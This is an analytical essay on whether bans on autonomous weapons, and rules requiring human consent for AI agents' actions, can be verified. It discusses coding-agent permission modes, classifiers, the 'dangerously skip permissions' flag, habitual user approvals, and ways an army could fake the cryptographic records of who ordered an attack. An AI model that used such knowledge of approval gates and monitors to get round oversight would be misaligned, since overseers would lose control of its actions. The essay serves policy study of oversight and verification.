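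A purpose-based rule for drones would depend on why an army has the target-selection software. The Geneva experts have already rejected purpose as a criterion, so it would be hard to bring back. The condition about quantities would also be much less useful for software. Several hundred tonnes of a chemical are more suspicious than a few kilograms, but an army with one legitimate copy of a program can install it on any number of drones. Inspectors could still compare the number of drones with their declared purpose. For example, twenty thousand armed quadcopters would be hard to justify as the defence of one airfield. But an army could say they were remotely operated weapons, which it may own in any number.

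### Accounting for scarce material

A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and civilian power programmes may have both. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. International inspectors check these declarations by measuring the material, comparing buildings with their declared layouts and keeping facilities under surveillance. A discrepancy may mean someone has diverted material to a bomb programme.

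The accounts cover only material that a state has declared. Baker found that the older safeguards, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections, governments strengthened the system considerably. Inspectors now make more use of tips from intelligence agencies and can more easily investigate suspicious sites. Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger system, though a successful violation might still be secret.

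The method requires a permanent inspectorate inside a civilian industry and an ingredient that is scarce, necessary and hard to make. Baker thinks specialised chips could be that ingredient for training large AI models, which takes thousands of them. Drones are different because a cheap hobbyist computer can be enough to select targets, and no inspectorate could track every such computer. Warheads are easier to count, but permitted and prohibited drones use the same ones.

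### Bans without inspectors

States have often agreed to bans without inspections, relying on their intelligence services to detect violations or not checking at all. A 1995 protocol to the CCW prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspections and permits other military lasers, such as rangefinders, even though they might accidentally injure someone's eyes. States have complied with the ban fairly well, possibly because few armies wanted the weapon much.

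The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent. It prohibits developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, but the talks failed in 2001.

Treaties covering features that inspectors could not see are common. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an April research sprint at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. It classified their oversight as independent verification, self-reporting by states, consultation between the parties only, or none. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight, the largest group. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. New START, the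 last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

One of the study's headings refers to 40 percent of regulated weapons, but the data are about agreements, and one agreement can cover many weapons or hardly any. The study also sorts agreements by their provisions for oversight, and a treaty without any can still be verifiable if the weapons are visible to satellites. Wan and colleagues count the SALT talks among the achievements of an age of independent inspection, though the resulting agreements had no on-site inspectors and relied on each side's own satellites.

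Wan and colleagues recommend copying the process that produced the cluster munitions treaty, in which willing states negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and could outvote objectors. The United States, Russia and China did not sign that treaty, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, but Wan and colleagues believe the treaty has damaged the reputations of states that use them. A ban on autonomous weapons could do the same if violators were caught, but catching them may be harder. Cluster munitions leave unexploded bomblets on the ground, whereas the debris of an autonomous drone may look exactly like that of a piloted one.

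### Why some technologies are easier to control

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) is the broadest attempt to explain this record. Its premise is that a treaty must give states enough information to detect cheating, but inspections must not expose so much that they weaken the inspected state. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology determine how severe this trade-off is.

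Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how developers build it, how users deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between the two. Integration is how widely armies and the economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. The more widely states use something, the more unrelated secrets an inspector will see. An inspector at a drone factory might learn a good deal about a country's other drones, while a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about its tanks.

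Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 weapon technologies. Some of these changed character over time, so there are 29 episodes in all.

| Technology | Main obstacle | Episodes | Examples | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Little | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early space technology | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Detecting cheating | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Intrusive inspections or narrow rules, sometimes no deal |
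| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Exposing secrets | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Reliance on intelligence, or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Both | 5 | Drones after 2006, cyber weapons, biotechnology after 1953, motor vehicles, space technology after 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Some technologies fall into what is called the "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections to detect cheating but cannot accept them because of what the inspectors would learn. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only arms control agreement that covers technologies in this group.

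The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. One difficulty was that a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified, and that inspections could reveal sensitive information about American satellites.

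This is persuasive because the same governments were reaching other agreements at the time, so bad relations alone can't explain why the anti-satellite talks failed. They signed SALT II in June 1979 while the first anti-satellite talks were making no progress, and accepted detailed missile inspections in 1987 as the last round began.

Drones moved into the dead zone during the period studied. Until 2006 they were nearly all military, and a Predator needed a base and data links that hobbyists did not have. The US aviation authority issued its first commercial drone licence in 2006 and had issued more than 1.1 million by 2019. In 1987 states had agreed on export controls for drones that could carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, but by 2012 these rules covered only 7 percent of drone systems. Attempts to limit cyber weapons were no more successful. Russia repeatedly proposed a treaty at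 the United Nations, but the United States opposed it. The norms that all UN members accepted in 2021 are not binding and provide for no verification.

The study has some weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe judged each technology as high or low on both properties after reading its history, and their code book leaves the researcher to decide how to weigh the evidence. They rated drones as one category, which includes both the Reaper and the quadcopter, although they concede that some advanced drones remained almost exclusively military. A treaty on large drones alone might therefore fall outside the dead zone. They also say that five of the 29 episodes neither support nor contradict their theory.

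Vaynman and Volpe's theory is also somewhat hard to prove wrong. It predicts no agreement on biological weapons, yet they count the Biological Weapons Convention as support because it is so poorly verified. Other causes are also difficult to exclude. Officials said that verification was the obstacle to an anti-satellite treaty, but Altmann has pointed out that governments sometimes say this about treaties they dislike for other reasons. The United States may have refused to discuss a cyber treaty as much because of its own advantages as because of inspections. Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics matters and claim only that technology has an effect of its own.

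The study is also an imperfect match for autonomous weapons, because it examines whether observers can tell military drones from civilian ones, while a ban on autonomy requires them to tell autonomous military drones from other military drones. In 1995 anyone could have recognised a Predator as a military aircraft, but its appearance would not have shown who or what was choosing its targets. The study's reasoning still applies, and the prospects for a ban are probably worse, because the autonomous and non-autonomous versions can share an airframe, a base and a crew.

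Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because the signs of its use lie in source code that states won't disclose. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, and watch what the systems do. But a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

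## Is autonomy in a commercial AI agent just as hard to see?

An inspector checking a commercial agent, like one checking a drone, wants to know whether the system waits for a person before it acts. In both cases, that depends on software. But many agents are services that one company runs for millions of customers, and that company can often see the kind of settings that no military would show an arms inspector.

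### The parts of an agent

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, to repair a program that fails a test. The model, a neural network on Anthropic's servers, only produces text, so to do anything else, such as open a file or run a command, it has to write a request for a tool. The scaffold on the programmer's computer receives the request and checks it against the permissions, a list of what the agent may and may not do. If the list doesn't settle whether the request is allowed, it goes to the approval gate, where the scaffold displays the command and waits for a yes or no. After a yes, the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished.

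In simplified form, the scaffold looks like this:

```
unattended = 0
repeat:
    request = model(task, history)
    if request is "finished": stop
    if request is in PREAPPROVED and unattended < LIMIT:
        unattended = unattended + 1
    else:
        unattended = 0
        if REVIEWER(request) is "no":
            add "refused" to history
            start the next repeat
    add the result of run(request) to history
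```

In the cautious version, PREAPPROVED is empty and REVIEWER shows each request to the programmer, so every command waits for her approval. If she puts all commands into PREAPPROVED and sets LIMIT to 5, the scaffold shows her only about every sixth command. If she raises LIMIT to 10,000, she can go home for the night. If she instead leaves PREAPPROVED empty and has REVIEWER send each request to a second model, every command still needs approval, but not from a person. The model that does the work and the computer stay the same throughout.

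Real products have such settings. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the Claude Code manual, describes rules that pre-approve or block particular tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a flag, "dangerously skip permissions", that turns off all permission prompts and is dangerous, as its name suggests.

The second model is now standard. Claude Code used to ask before each command by default, but since 14 August 2026 new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

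Ford imagined weapons getting consent from another algorithm. This is an advertised feature of coding assistants, and a user can switch it on or off with a keyboard shortcut.

### Users who approve everything

An agent can also become autonomous without any change to its code or settings if its user approves every request. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more carefully than commands.

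Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one prompt that displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

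By Bayes' theorem, such an approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. An approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by the approval rate for dangerous commands, divided by the approval rate for safe ones. The testers approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands. If the 97 percent among ordinary users is a fair stand-in for safe commands, the ratio is about 0.89, so a human's approval lowers the odds of danger by only about 11 percent. After fifty prompts, it lowers them by about 2 percent. These numbers are rough because they combine two different groups of people, and the testers, in a test environment, risked less than programmers working with their own files. Still, an inspector who read the scaffold would find a working approval gate, and the record would show a person's consent to every command.

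A rule requiring human consent would prohibit auto mode, even though it stopped far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's tests. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation does not make people behave safely, but points out that the classifier still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. A second model may prevent damage better than human approval does, but it cannot satisfy a requirement that a person decide.

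Many users had already removed the prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Some of the rules are broader than they look. A rule that allows any Python program permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Auto mode suspends such rules while it is running.

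Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how these habits develop. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. The median stretch of unattended work before Claude stopped lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches were growing. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, then declined somewhat from mid-January. These figures predate the new default, so unattended work is probably more common now.

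Experienced users interrupt Claude in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, so it advises against laws that would require a human to approve every action. That advice is plausible for code, which a programmer can test and usually restore. It is less convincing for a payment or a deleted database, where an interruption ten seconds later may come too late. A higher interruption rate also doesn't show that users interrupt at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

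Two customers with identical software can give their agents very different amounts of autonomy. Inspecting the product can therefore show that a human is able to refuse, but not that anyone seriously considers refusing.

### Two ways to measure autonomy

There is no single accepted measure of autonomy in AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists scales based on the tasks an agent can perform, on its role in dealing with the user, and on the user's role in dealing with the agent. The difficulty of the tasks is mostly irrelevant to a rule about human consent, because a very capable agent can still wait for permission.

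In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to assess autonomy from the scaffold's code without running the agent. They rated ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, as low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions the application can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it involves humans, and how well people can observe it. The raters looked for particular settings. One, "human_input_mode", can be ALWAYS, TERMINATE or NEVER. Another limits how many automatic replies an agent may give in a row, much like LIMIT in the example above.

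Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, meaning that at least their main agents never consult the user. The three raters agreed fairly well on this attribute, with a kappa of 0.65 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For actions, kappa was only 0.30, partly because developers can add tools that don't appear in the standard settings.

The method can find missing gates in thousands of public programs with little effort. It can also show which defaults matter, since most developers kept AutoGen's. But a gate in the code may be weaker than it looks. An agent set to ALWAYS can still continue after a delay if the developer gave it an automatic reply, and an agent that talks to the user may also direct several others that never do. The method works best when the developer chooses the settings. In Claude Code the user picks the mode,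 so the code contains both the cautious and the autonomous versions, and a rater would have to look at each customer's configuration.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead define five levels by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent, and a consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues describe one research assistant at all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer. Like the pseudocode, their example shows that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels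 to sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's autonomy level by having it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it counts as fully autonomous. If it doesn't, a tester starts to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and later by giving advice, until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

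This test can detect things that code inspection misses, such as an agent that asks for approval but goes ahead when nobody answers. However, its results may not distinguish restraint from incompetence. An agent with no approval gate that can't complete a task will need help, and so get a lower autonomy rating than it should. The test also can't detect users who approve requests out of habit, because the tester is presumably paying attention. Feng and colleagues ask how developers could prevent this "meaningless rubber stamping".

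Their definitions also allow a "user" to be another AI agent, which makes sense for engineers who connect agents to each other. But an agent could then have an AI approver, and so rank below full autonomy, with no person involved. A regulator who borrowed the scale for a rule on human control would have to specify that the approver is human.

### Three places where an agent can run

What an outsider can learn about an agent depends on who operates its scaffold and model. Providers usually run consumer agents on their own servers. Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own cloud computer (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). A Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and uses read-only tools to look for ways to help while its owner is away (Reynar, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, 2026). Dots became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December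 and are on by default for large organisations (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Meta's Muse also runs in the cloud and had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by 21 October (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). About a quarter of the people who set up Muse use it daily (Сизов, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, 2026).

Each action Muse proposes goes to a separate agent called Sentinel, which allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Sentinel runs outside the sealed-off part of the machine where Muse works, and Muse can't override it, according to Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026). Purchases and outgoing emails need the user's consent, but Sentinel can allow less risky tasks that the user has authorised before. Meta's executives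 told Axios that too many requests would lead people to approve them reflexively.

The user of a commercial AI agent can see its permissions and a record of its actions. The provider operates the gate, so it can usually find out how the gate is set. For example, it could count the accounts that let the agent send email without asking, whereas inspectors can't make a similar count for drones. An outsider depends on what the provider discloses, but can open an account and test whether a purchase triggers a request for consent. Because millions of accounts run the same software, one such test is good evidence about the others, unless users have changed their settings or the provider treats the inspector's account differently.

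The provider may soon see less of what an agent does. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a version, due later that year, that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so even Meta can't read it. This is good for privacy, but a regulator could no longer find out from Meta what happened inside the machine.

In the next arrangement, a business writes its own scaffold and calls a hosted model over the internet. In the agent that issues refunds to unhappy customers, the model sends the business a request for a refund. The scaffold either waits for a clerk to approve it or pays at once. In both cases it reports back that the refund went through, so the model's provider receives the same text. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its study of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. It can't see whether a person reviews an action afterwards or whether a financial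 trade took place, and it has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session.

Anthropic used its model to estimate that a human was involved in some way in 73 percent of these tool calls. The true share is probably lower, because the model's "no human involved" labels were nearly always correct, but it sometimes labeled a call as involving a human when none was involved.

The provider still has more evidence than an inspector looking at a drone. Clerks take minutes to answer, go home in the evening and sometimes refuse. If every refund request is approved within a second, at all hours, the business probably has no clerk. Each request adds evidence, whereas repeated inspections of identical drones add none. But a business that wanted to hide its autonomy could easily add random delays and a few fake refusals.

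The last arrangement is an open-weight model on private hardware. The owner has the model, the scaffold and the records, and the model's developer may know only that someone downloaded a copy. Outsiders see emails, payments and web traffic, which could also have come from a person. This arrangement is harder to inspect than a drone, which is at least a physical object that inspectors can count.

The four premises of the argument about weapons hold to different degrees in the three places:

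| Premise | Provider's servers | Business's scaffold, hosted model | Open-weight model, private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same machine with or without a human in charge | True | True | True |
| The difference is software or a setting | True, apart from users' habits | True, apart from users' habits | True, apart from users' habits |
| The owner can change it minutes after an inspection | True, but the provider can track changes | True, and only the business sees the change | True, and only the owner sees the change |
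| Inspection exposes secrets | Partly: settings reveal much less than messages | Largely: the scaffold contains business methods | Largely: the inspector needs access to the owner's machine |

The argument is therefore weakest for agents that run entirely on a provider's servers. A company that operates both the agent and its gate can check the setting continuously, without reading anyone's mail, so it can detect a quick change after an inspection. A regulator still has to trust or audit the company, but it has only a few large companies to deal with. The argument applies at least as strongly to open-weight models on private hardware as it does to drones.

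### Banning tool use altogether

Forbidding models from using tools at all would be the equivalent of banning all armed uncrewed vehicles. A model that can only converse can't issue a refund, whether or not a clerk is involved. Such a ban would go much further than the one Mitchell and colleagues proposed.

The ban would be fairly easy to check on a provider's servers. An inspector could open an account, offer the model a tool and see whether it produces a request to use it. But a tool request is just text, so if providers removed the official interface, a business could ask the model to write its next command as ordinary text and add a few lines of code to execute the reply. The provider would see a customer asking for commands, as programmers often do, and couldn't tell whether a person or a program runs them. An effective ban would therefore have to cover the scaffold too, which raises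 the same problem as before. An open-weight model has no provider that could remove the interface.

A ban on tools would also block a great deal of useful work. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic studied, and only 0.8 percent of all the calls appeared to be irreversible. A ban would stop the other 99.2 percent too, including those that people had carefully approved, and would even take away an agent's calculator. Feng and colleagues separate an agent's ability to act from its freedom to act unsupervised, and this ban would remove the ability to control the freedom. Altmann thought it was too late to ban armed drones. With more than 10 million Muse accounts and Dots on sale worldwide, a ban on tools would face at least as much resistance as a ban on armed drones.

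A narrower rule could prohibit only dangerous tools, such as those that make payments or send messages. But if the agent may still run code and reach the internet, it can write a program that does the same things. Cihon and colleagues put code execution in their highest category for this reason. Prohibiting code execution as well would rule out most coding assistants, which are the most common agents.

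Payments may be an exception, because money has to pass through a company outside the agent. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that when a Dot shops with OpenAI's Wallet, the user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. A bank could require a similar check for every online payment, whichever model or scaffold prepared it, and the agent's owner couldn't remove the check by editing a setting. But people could still scan their fingerprint without reading the bill, and OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchases over time.

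## Can records and wreckage show whether a human ordered an attack?

Inspectors who can't tell in advance whether a drone will wait for an order can still investigate afterwards whether someone gave one. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, conceded that verifying a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical, but thought it might well be possible to verify a requirement that a human decide on each use of force. He still wanted states to declare a ban on the weapons, but inspectors would check attacks. A drone could contain almost any software, as long as a person ordered every strike and the owner could prove it.

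### How the sealed records would work

Gubrud and Altmann sketched a way to prove that a human ordered an attack in 2013, and Altmann added details in 2024. Their scheme covers remotely operated weapons, which a treaty would still permit. For each attack, the operator's console records the video and other data on the screen, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes might be stored on physical keys that the two people must guard and that the weapon needs in order to work. The recording starts just before the operator selects a target and ends with the order to attack, or shortly after it in Altmann's version.

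The army keeps the recording and gives outsiders only a hash, a short code computed from it. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code. The same file always produces the same code, but changing one pixel in one frame produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a video from its code or to make a second video with the same code. The chance that an altered file would match by accident is about 1 in 10^77.

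An army can commit itself to a recording on the day of the attack, without showing it to anyone, by publishing a hash, which is a code computed from the file. If the army edits the recording later, it will no longer match the hash. But a match only proves that the file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. If the army stages a false recording and computes the hash from that, the two will still match.

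A device on the console stores the hash with the time of the order, and the two together form a "use of force identifier". Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", as opposed to a black box, because its hardware and software would be public.

The weapon also carries a glass box. When the box detects that a missile has launched or a gun has fired, it stores the time and a hash of the weapon's data. Immediately after the attack, the console's box sends its identifier over the radio link, and the weapon's box stores a copy. An order with a later time stamp than the shot can't have caused it. If the weapon's box has no copy of the identifier, there is no evidence that the weapon was in contact with that console.

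An international treaty body would register all the weapons, inspect the boxes periodically and download the identifiers. Altmann would also let the body collect them more often from a national server. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who broke into the database would learn nothing useful. This seems slightly too optimistic, because the time stamps would reveal how many attacks an army carries out and when.

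Once a recording no longer matters to the fighting, the treaty body can request it, compute the hash itself and compare the two codes. Altmann expects a delay of months, but probably not much more than a year. That is soon enough to embarrass a government. But Nitze's standard requires detection in time to respond, and the delay may be too long for that if autonomous weapons can decide a war in weeks.

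### An invented strike

Suppose a large drone fires a missile at a military truck.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 14:03:10 | The operator selects the truck on the screen | Videos of the screen and the operator's hands |
| 14:03:38 | The commander approves the attack | The commander's code in the console recording |
| 14:03:50.0 | The operator presses the fire button | The console's box stores a hash of the recording, with this time |
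| 14:03:50.8 | The missile leaves the drone | The drone's box stores this time and a hash of the drone's data |
| 14:03:52 | The console's identifier reaches the drone | A copy in the drone's box |
| 3 June | Inspectors visit the base | They test both boxes and download the identifiers |
| 9 February | The treaty body requests the recording | The hash of the recording matches the one from May |

Now suppose the drone fired by itself and the army wants to hide this. The army could film an operator pressing the button that evening, but the console's time stamp would be hours later than the shot. It could also replace the video after the June inspection, but the hash would no longer match.

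An army has better options if it prepares its deception in advance. A program could pick the truck and light a lamp, and a soldier could press the button whenever the lamp goes on. Or the army could feed the console false commands and a computer-generated video of a busy operator. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and claim only that the evidence can be made hard to forge. Clock drift is another problem. The order and the shot are 0.8 seconds apart in this example, but an ordinary quartz clock can drift by a second or two in a day, so the boxes would have to synchronise their clocks often, possibly while the enemy was jamming the satellite signals that many devices use to set the time.

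Altmann sees no large technical or financial obstacle to the scheme, because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. He considers political will the main problem. The scheme uses well-understood cryptography, but nobody appears to have tested the design. In 2024 he listed simulations, hardware tests and a systematic study of cheating as work still to be done. There seems to have been no published trial since, and no detailed technical critique.

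### Random audits and missing records

The treaty body couldn't review every attack in a large war. It could investigate suspicious ones, and Gubrud suggested adding a quota of random checks. If a share p of the recorded attacks breaks the rule and inspectors check n of them at random, then

P(at least one violation found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1 percent and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of attacks, so 300 would work about as well for a million attacks as for 10,000. But if only one attack in a thousand breaks the rule, inspectors need about 3,000 checks to reach the same 95 percent.

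The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. If they recognise only half of the staged recordings, 300 checks have about a 78 percent chance of catching at least one. Getting back to 95 percent takes about 600 checks, which is still manageable.

The more serious problem is that inspectors draw their sample from a list the army supplies. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 attacks, 100 of them autonomously, and uses drones without glass boxes for those 100. The list then contains only the 9,900 attacks that humans ordered, and inspectors could check every one without finding a violation. An army that breaks the rule on purpose will leave its violations off the list, so random sampling works only if the list is complete.

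If reports of a test in Ukraine are correct, an attack by drones operating without human control stayed hidden from the public for about two years, even in a closely watched war. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes ten quadcopters that flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024. The public learned of it in June 2026, after the manufacturer told New Scientist. No treaty required Ukraine to record the attack, so this was not a failure of verification.

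Inspectors could try to get around the problem by listing attacks known from videos, hospital records and enemy complaints, then asking the army for the recording of each. Altmann suggests gathering witness statements and searching the internet for signs of violations. Documenting even a small share of attacks would help. If outsiders document 2 percent of all attacks, and each of the 100 unrecorded attacks independently has a 2 percent chance of being documented, the chance that they document at least one of the 100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent.

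However, the army can reply that an artillery shell or someone else's drone caused the damage. Outsiders then have to show whose weapon it was, and the identifiers may not help because they include the time but not the location, which Gubrud mentions only as a possible addition.

Registration would also make it harder to hide attacks, at least with large drones. Inspectors could count the aircraft and compare the missiles an army has bought with those still in storage. They probably couldn't do this for the 9 million drones that Ukraine planned to buy in 2026. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a related system of "passports" for tracking warheads without revealing secrets. This approach suits warheads better than small drones, because states own only thousands of warheads, and soldiers assemble some small drones in workshops near the front.

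### What a valid record says about human judgement

A genuine recording shows that a person gave a command and that the link worked, but not that the person thought about the target. Gubrud and Altmann saw this problem in the American military directive of the time, which required an operator to "select" targets but didn't make clear what that meant. Selecting could mean moving a cursor onto a vehicle, or just saying "Go" when only one group of possible targets was on the screen.

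They therefore proposed strict standards. The operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it. The commander would have to hold fire without enough information to tell soldiers from civilians independently of a machine's assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data. Inspectors could easily check the two actions on video, but not the commander's reasons, which would be much harder to verify. Taken literally, the ban on preprocessing would also rule out many ordinary military sensors.

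The dispute over Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza, is partly about how carefully officers checked the targets it marked. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. According to the report, officers often confirmed only that the target was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

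A sealed recording of the strike would fit both accounts, because humans approved the targets in both. The recording would start shortly before someone selected a building or vehicle on a screen, but an analyst might have put the man on the target list days earlier. To settle the dispute, investigators would need the intelligence file and logs showing what the analyst opened and for how long. Most armies would guard these even more closely than drone video.

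A log showing that an analyst approved a name in twenty seconds doesn't prove negligence, since other people may have spent hours on the same file. Several hundred such logs would be more informative than one. If analysts approved nearly every name within half a minute, including names that later proved wrong, their approval would be about as weak a check as that of programmers who approve every command a coding agent proposes.

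An attack under real human control can also be a crime. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026) describes a Russian drone that pursued a 52-year-old street trader through a market in Kherson on 4 August. The man held up a handful of garlic to the camera to show the operator that he sold vegetables. The drone exploded anyway and wounded him. If a human was flying it, as the article says, the attack complied with a rule against autonomy. The recording would still be evidence of an attack on a civilian, so the army has a strong reason not to hand it over.

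### Jamming and one-way drones

Many attack drones blow up along with their target, which would destroy their glass box. Altmann suggests that such a drone send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This evidence is weaker because the same unit controls both halves of it in one place, and no device on the weapon independently registers the attack. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for these weapons still have to be worked out.

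The drone can't send anything when the enemy jams the link, which is also when autonomy is most useful. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* points out that human control over each attack requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. It argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three.

Suppose a drone loses its signal 500 metres from a truck. If the pilot has already locked it onto the truck, the computer is only carrying out the pilot's decision, but otherwise the computer may choose a target itself. A treaty could require the recording to show the lock before the signal fails, and count any other strike without a link as a violation. But if a drone without a lock found its own target, the army could report that it had crashed after losing its signal, as many drones do. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable avoid radio jamming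 and could send a complete recording, though the cable limits their range.

The Lieber Institute post proposes changing the rule instead. Commanders would choose a program with certified capabilities and mark areas on a map where it may act with a certain degree of autonomy for a limited time. This would be easier to verify, because an army could seal the map and the order before launch, when jamming doesn't matter, and inspectors could later compare them with the place and time of the strike. But the rule would be much weaker, because no human would have to approve each attack.

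### Evidence that does not depend on the owner

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, looks for evidence that outsiders can gather without the attacker's help. An autonomous weapon may react faster than any human could. A swarm of several hundred drones is unlikely to have a human pilot for each drone, particularly if the drones change their behaviour in response to events. Altmann similarly suggests looking for swarms that split into more independent groups than the available operators could control.

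These signs are suggestive at best. To measure a reaction time, an observer has to know when the target first came into the drone's view. A large number of drones proves little by itself, because an army can send hundreds along pre-programmed satellite-navigation routes to fixed points.

Wreckage can provide more evidence, since a recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video. If the drone has no means of receiving remote commands, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence that it operated autonomously, though drones that fly to fixed coordinates are an exception. He doesn't consider an AI chip conclusive evidence of autonomy, but he treats the lack of one as strong evidence against it. The latter view seems too confident now that some Russian drones reportedly select targets using a computer made for hobbyists.

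Kallenborn acknowledges that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data. Investigators also lack the reference copies of software and components that are often available for commercial drones. He calls for more research into whether forensics can show that a weapon is able to operate autonomously. Here too, there seems to have been no controlled trial in which investigators examined wrecks without knowing which drones had been autonomous. Two real cases give some idea of how well his methods work.

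### Libya, 2020

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described a spring 2020 offensive by Libya's UN-backed government against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel wrote that drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, a quadcopter that dives onto its target, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and convoys. It also wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, but gave no source for this claim.

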